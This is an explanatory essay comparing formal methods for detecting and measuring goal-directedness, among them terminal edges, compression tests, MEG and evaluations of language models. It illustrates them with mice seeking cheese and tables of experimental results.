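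The test gives a yes-or-no result whatever threshold the tester picks. With enough rounds, a mouse whose rate of going right falls from 70% to 69% gets the same arrow as one that switches completely. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, think this fits badly with Dennett's view that agency comes in degrees. The size of the response alone wouldn't be a good measure of degree, because it depends on the change the tester makes. An ideal mouse doesn't respond at all when q for the cheese drops from 0.9 to 0.6, but switches completely when it drops to 0.4.

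### Whether anyone has to run it

MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, describe its algorithm as theoretical and not usable in practice. Kenton and colleagues work through their examples by reasoning about what each system would do. Nobody seems to have published a run of the full procedure on a real system. Later researchers have simulated related cases, such as countries that vote on pollution and agents whose choices reveal a causal model, but not the search for terminal edges.

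When a reader asked about the resources the algorithms require, Tom Everitt replied that their practicality was almost irrelevant, because the work was mainly valuable for clarifying concepts. The reader pointed out that the paper repeatedly mentions causal experiments, empirical data and real systems. Everitt conceded that he had put it slightly too strongly. He said it does matter that experiments could detect agents in principle, because this grounds people's thinking even when they can't run the experiments. He didn't claim to have an algorithm that could list all the agents in an environment, which he considered impossible, at least for now.

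The actor-critic example supports him. Anyone who knows how an actor works can work out what it would do if its scores changed, so we can see without training anything that Christiano's drawing had the wrong labels. But we usually don't know how a large trained network would respond, and that is what we want to find out. A thought experiment can't tell us, because we have to assume the response to run it.

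### Explaining behaviour by a goal

If the tester can't intervene, she can still ask whether a goal explains what she has seen. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes a device as a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimises. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer, from behaviour alone, the probability that a system is one or the other. The paper illustrates this with an object moving around a simple grid.

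A simplified version shows why it can work. Suppose a mouse faces 20 different mazes, each with one choice between left and right, and always goes towards the cheese. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible lists of 20 choices. If the mouse is a device and every list is equally likely, the chance of the observed list is about one in a million. If the mouse is an agent with one of 100 equally likely goals, including reaching the cheese, the chance is at least one in 100. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now favour "agent" by about 10,000 to one.

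Kenton and colleagues call this a compression test, because a goal is a much shorter description than a list of choices. They object that a single binary choice leaves nothing to compress, because "goes right" is already as short as "wants the cheese". They also object that the test uses only what the system actually does. It may therefore count the rock in the pipe as an agent, because the goal of stopping the water predicts the rock's size very well.

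Both objections apply to the two mice on the ice. As long as both mice go right, Orseau and colleagues' method has no evidence to tell them apart. More varied evidence would help, as the 20 mazes show. If the record included rounds after the cheese had moved, the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese would predict the live mouse's behaviour but not the clockwork mouse's. The second objection is therefore mainly to watching a system in a single situation, and less to using Bayes' rule.

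### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues also measure how well a goal predicts behaviour, but they give a score instead of a probability. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), works as follows:

1. Choose a variable that might be a decision and a utility function that it might be optimising.
2. For every expected utility that is possible, from the lowest to the highest, find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies represent agents at every level of competence.
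3. Pick the one that best predicts what the system does.
4. Subtract the score for guessing at random.

For a single decision with n options, the formula is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^*}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi^*(D \mid \text{what the agent sees}) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

where π is the system's actual policy and π* ranges over the policies from step 2. With several decisions, the terms are added up. The score is 0 for a system that chooses at random or can't affect the utility, and log n for one that always makes the uniquely best choice. Doubling the utility function doesn't change it.

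In MacDermott and colleagues' own example, there is no ice, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse can see it. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction is a policy that does the same, which gives

$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 = -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69. A clockwork mouse that always goes right scores 0, because it finds the cheese half the time, which is no better than chance.

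On our original ice, where neither mouse sees the cheese, MEG can't distinguish the two mice. Always going right is the only way to reach the cheese in 70% of rounds, so both get the maximum score of 0.69. If the tester moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, the clockwork mouse gets the worst possible result but still scores 0.69, because MEG gives reliably getting the worst result the same score for goal-directedness as reliably getting the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative in such cases. The clockwork mouse would then go from 0.69 to −0.69 when the cheese moved, while the live mouse would stay at 0.69.

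The rock also scores high. If it could have been any of ten sizes and only one blocks the pipe, its score is ln 10 = 2.30. If the tester then fits a wider pipe that only another of those sizes would block, the score falls to ln 10 − ln 9 = 0.11. MacDermott and colleagues call this dependence on a particular situation the main drawback of MEG, and suggest that applying MEG under interventions might fix it.

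MEG is also less suited to separating ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a target only through some intermediate variables, it is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target, when any utility function over each is allowed. The mouse can affect the cheese only through its position, so its score for position is at least as high as its score for cheese. This helps a tester look for a distant goal, because signs of it will also appear in nearer variables. But to find out whether the mouse values the right-hand square for its own sake, the tester still has to feed the mouse somewhere else.

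### What MEG found in experiments

MacDermott and colleagues computed MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row. In 30% of moves, wind pushes it up an extra square. They measured its goal-directedness towards the real reward and towards the utility function a small neural network found to best explain its behaviour.

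The first experiment used policies that act at random some of the time and otherwise make the best move.

| Share of random moves | MEG, real reward | MEG, best-fitting utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall as the policy becomes more random. The second experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by adding goal squares.

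| Goal squares | MEG, real reward | MEG, best-fitting utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the real reward mostly falls as the task gets easier, since success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting utility stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, just as it would if it wanted only those. With one goal square, the best-fitting utility scores lower than the real reward, which shouldn't happen if the network can represent the real reward. The search for a utility function can get stuck, so it guarantees only a lower bound on the highest possible score.

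MEG needs no list of mechanisms, but it requires the ability to run different policies in the environment, and computing it may be intractable for large systems. The score also depends heavily on which variables are chosen. Any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. A low score may just mean that nobody measured the right variable.

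### Systems that settle on a target

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as a physically closed system that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations, from many starting points and despite disturbances. The system contains both whatever is doing the optimising and whatever is being optimised. One example is a team of humans building a house, together with the materials and the site.

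The rock and its pipe don't qualify, because if someone knocks the rock out, nothing brings it back. A marble in a bowl qualifies, since it rolls to the bottom from wherever we release it. On a long, dry row of squares, both mice qualify, but with different targets. The live mouse ends up at the cheese, even if someone moves the cheese and gives the mouse time to learn, while the clockwork mouse ends up at the right-hand wall.

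This leaves open which part of the system is the agent. One defence is that the question often has no good answer. A person's liver helps them earn money by keeping them alive, but it would be odd to say that the liver is optimising for money. Kenton and colleagues need an answer so that they know which variable to label as a decision. Flint suggests a further property, redirectability, which roughly means that changing one part of the system would send the system towards a different target. Kenton and colleagues object that changing almost any variable alters the outcome. Changing the mouse's tastes would send it to another square, but so would moving the cheese or reversing the ice.

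### Evaluating language models

A language model can fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't fully try. A success rate doesn't distinguish these, and MEG may not either. Suppose two mice each reach the cheese in 80% of rounds. The first has a poor sense of smell and can tell which side the cheese is on only 80% of the time, while the second can always tell. If the tester calculates MEG from the cheese's actual location, both score 0.19, although only the first is doing all it can. If the tester knew what each mouse smelled in each round and used that instead, the first would score 0.69 and the second would still score 0.19.

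Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They first estimate a model's relevant capabilities in controlled settings, then work out how well it would do on a larger task if it used them fully, and compare this with how well it actually does. If we score a coin toss as 0 and full use of one's abilities as 1, the mouse with the poor sense of smell gets 1 and the other gets (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

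The study used four main tasks to test models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Developers have since replaced many of these early 2025 models, so the method will stay relevant longer than the ranking. The method measures how fully a model pursues a goal it is given. It isn't designed to discover a goal that nobody specified, as a terminal edge is.

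*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to an intervention. The researchers first tested an agent's basic capabilities, then changed its environment in controlled ways and gave it tasks with several goals. The agent was robust to changes that left a task equally difficult and coped with goals that were only steps towards another, but harder tasks and irrelevant features that looked like goals affected it. The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the agent's internal activity to check whether it contained information about the goal before and after the agent reasoned.

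These changes are a little like moving cheese that the mouse can see. Success after such a change shows that a policy works in more than one environment, but the policy could still be a fixed rule, "go where the cheese is". To test for adaptation, the researchers would have to change what the agent's actions do and give the agent a chance to find out.

### Whether goal-directedness is there to be measured

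Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such measures cannot be objective and show only how well a formal model fits a system. They imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so trying to reach the hole looks the same as wandering at random. They also ask how anyone could tell whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

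A tester could answer some of these questions by intervening, for example by replacing the black hole with something the mouse can avoid, or swapping the cheese for another kind. But each answer allows a more specific question, and no finite set of experiments settles them all. This limits how precisely we can define "the mouse wants cheese", similar to how labels depend on the chosen variables, but the mouse's response to the moved cheese is still an objective fact.

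Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Linear and non-linear classifiers both did no better than chance, though Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that another kind might have succeeded. The result is weak evidence about large models, whose activity during a task may reveal more than a small network's weights.

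Rajcic and Søgaard have a stronger point about systems with several agents. If two mice each adjust to the other, methods built for a single agent no longer apply, and the computation needed to predict what both will do grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Leave-one-out discovery avoids that computation by setting one mouse's rule by hand, but it requires more experiments. Rajcic and Søgaard would instead simulate many agents together in realistic conditions and observe the results, without first deciding what the agents' goals are. That may be the better way to find out whether a system does harm, though it won't show what purpose the harm served.

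### Functional agency

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) adapts the informal definition from *Discovering Agents* for people who build AI systems. In their version, a system has "functional agency" if it generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions relate to outcomes, and, when that relation changes, adapts in a way that maintains or improves its performance.

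This is stricter than the original definition, which requires neither success nor a representation of outcomes. A finished thermostat fails under both.

Miehling and colleagues treat functional agency as a matter of degree. They rate language models fairly low on representing outcomes because they think the models have only correlations between prompts and responses, whereas an autonomous car models the effects of steering and braking. They say that language models can adapt through context and that humans can reflect on their own learning and change it. These ratings are judgements, not test results. The language model that lowered its take-off speed after overshooting a ledge was using what it had learned about the effects of its actions, so the low rating for representing outcomes seems wrong in at least some cases.

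### Measuring causal exchange

LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, measure how much a system and its environment affect each other. They draw a boundary between the two, flip one binary value on one side and record what changes on the other. Most of their experiments use cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules, with 10 cells as the system and 200 as its environment.

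They prove that some exchange is necessary for a particular kind of control. A controller faces an unpredictable challenge with two possible values and has to produce the matching result. The challenge can affect the result only through a chain from sensor to action to result. If the controller fails with probability ε, which must be below one half, each link in the chain has to carry at least

$$1 + \varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

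bits of information. For a failure rate of 21.2%, this is about 0.25 bits.

But exchanging information is not sufficient. LuValle and colleagues built two controllers from the same noisy parts, except that one always does the opposite of what the other would do. The links carry exactly the same amount of information in both, but in 100,000 trials each, the correct controller succeeded 78.8% of the time and the inverted one 21.2%.

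Flipping a value in a single run is an object-level intervention, so it doesn't show whether a rule adapts. The choice of boundary also matters. For one pair of rules, widening the system from 6 cells to 20 changed the balance of influence from mostly inward to mostly outward, though it also changed how many cells followed each rule.

Their statistical method is still a useful model for the agency test. It counts each complete starting condition as one unit of evidence, because cells and moments within the same run aren't independent. Similarly, 1,000 rounds with one mouse mostly show what that mouse learned, so learning about mice in general requires testing several.

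### Choosing a method

The table shows what a tester needs for the four general methods, and how each treats the rock and the two mice on the original ice.

| Method | What the tester needs | Rock in the pipe | Live and clockwork mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal edges | control over every mechanism, and time for the system to respond | not an agent | only the live mouse is an agent |
| Compression test | a record of behaviour and a range of possible goals | may count as an agent | no difference while both go right |
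| Optimising systems | ways to disturb the whole system and see where it settles | doesn't qualify | both qualify on a longer row, with different targets |
| MEG | a possible decision and goal, and the ability to run policies | high score | 0.69 for both |

The search for terminal edges is worth running on a small simulated system that is easy to retrain, since none of the other methods distinguishes ends from means by experiment. If retraining is impractical but the design is well understood, as in an actor-critic system, reasoning through the same experiments can at least reveal errors in the causal diagram.

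MEG suits a fixed policy that someone can run but not retrain. The tester should compute it in several versions of the environment and use the signed score, because even a rock can appear goal-directed when tested in only one version. If she has only old records, the compression test is better, as long as they cover varied situations. For a language model with a stated task, she should first measure its capabilities separately, or she may mistake inability for a lack of effort.

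If a researcher suspects that a language model has a goal nobody gave it, she can run a small part of the causal test. She changes what one of the model's actions does, lets the model see the results, and checks whether it starts choosing differently. If it does, she checks the suspected goal against the two conditions for a terminal edge. A few such experiments can provide good evidence of a goal, but they can't rule one out, because she may have changed the wrong thing.
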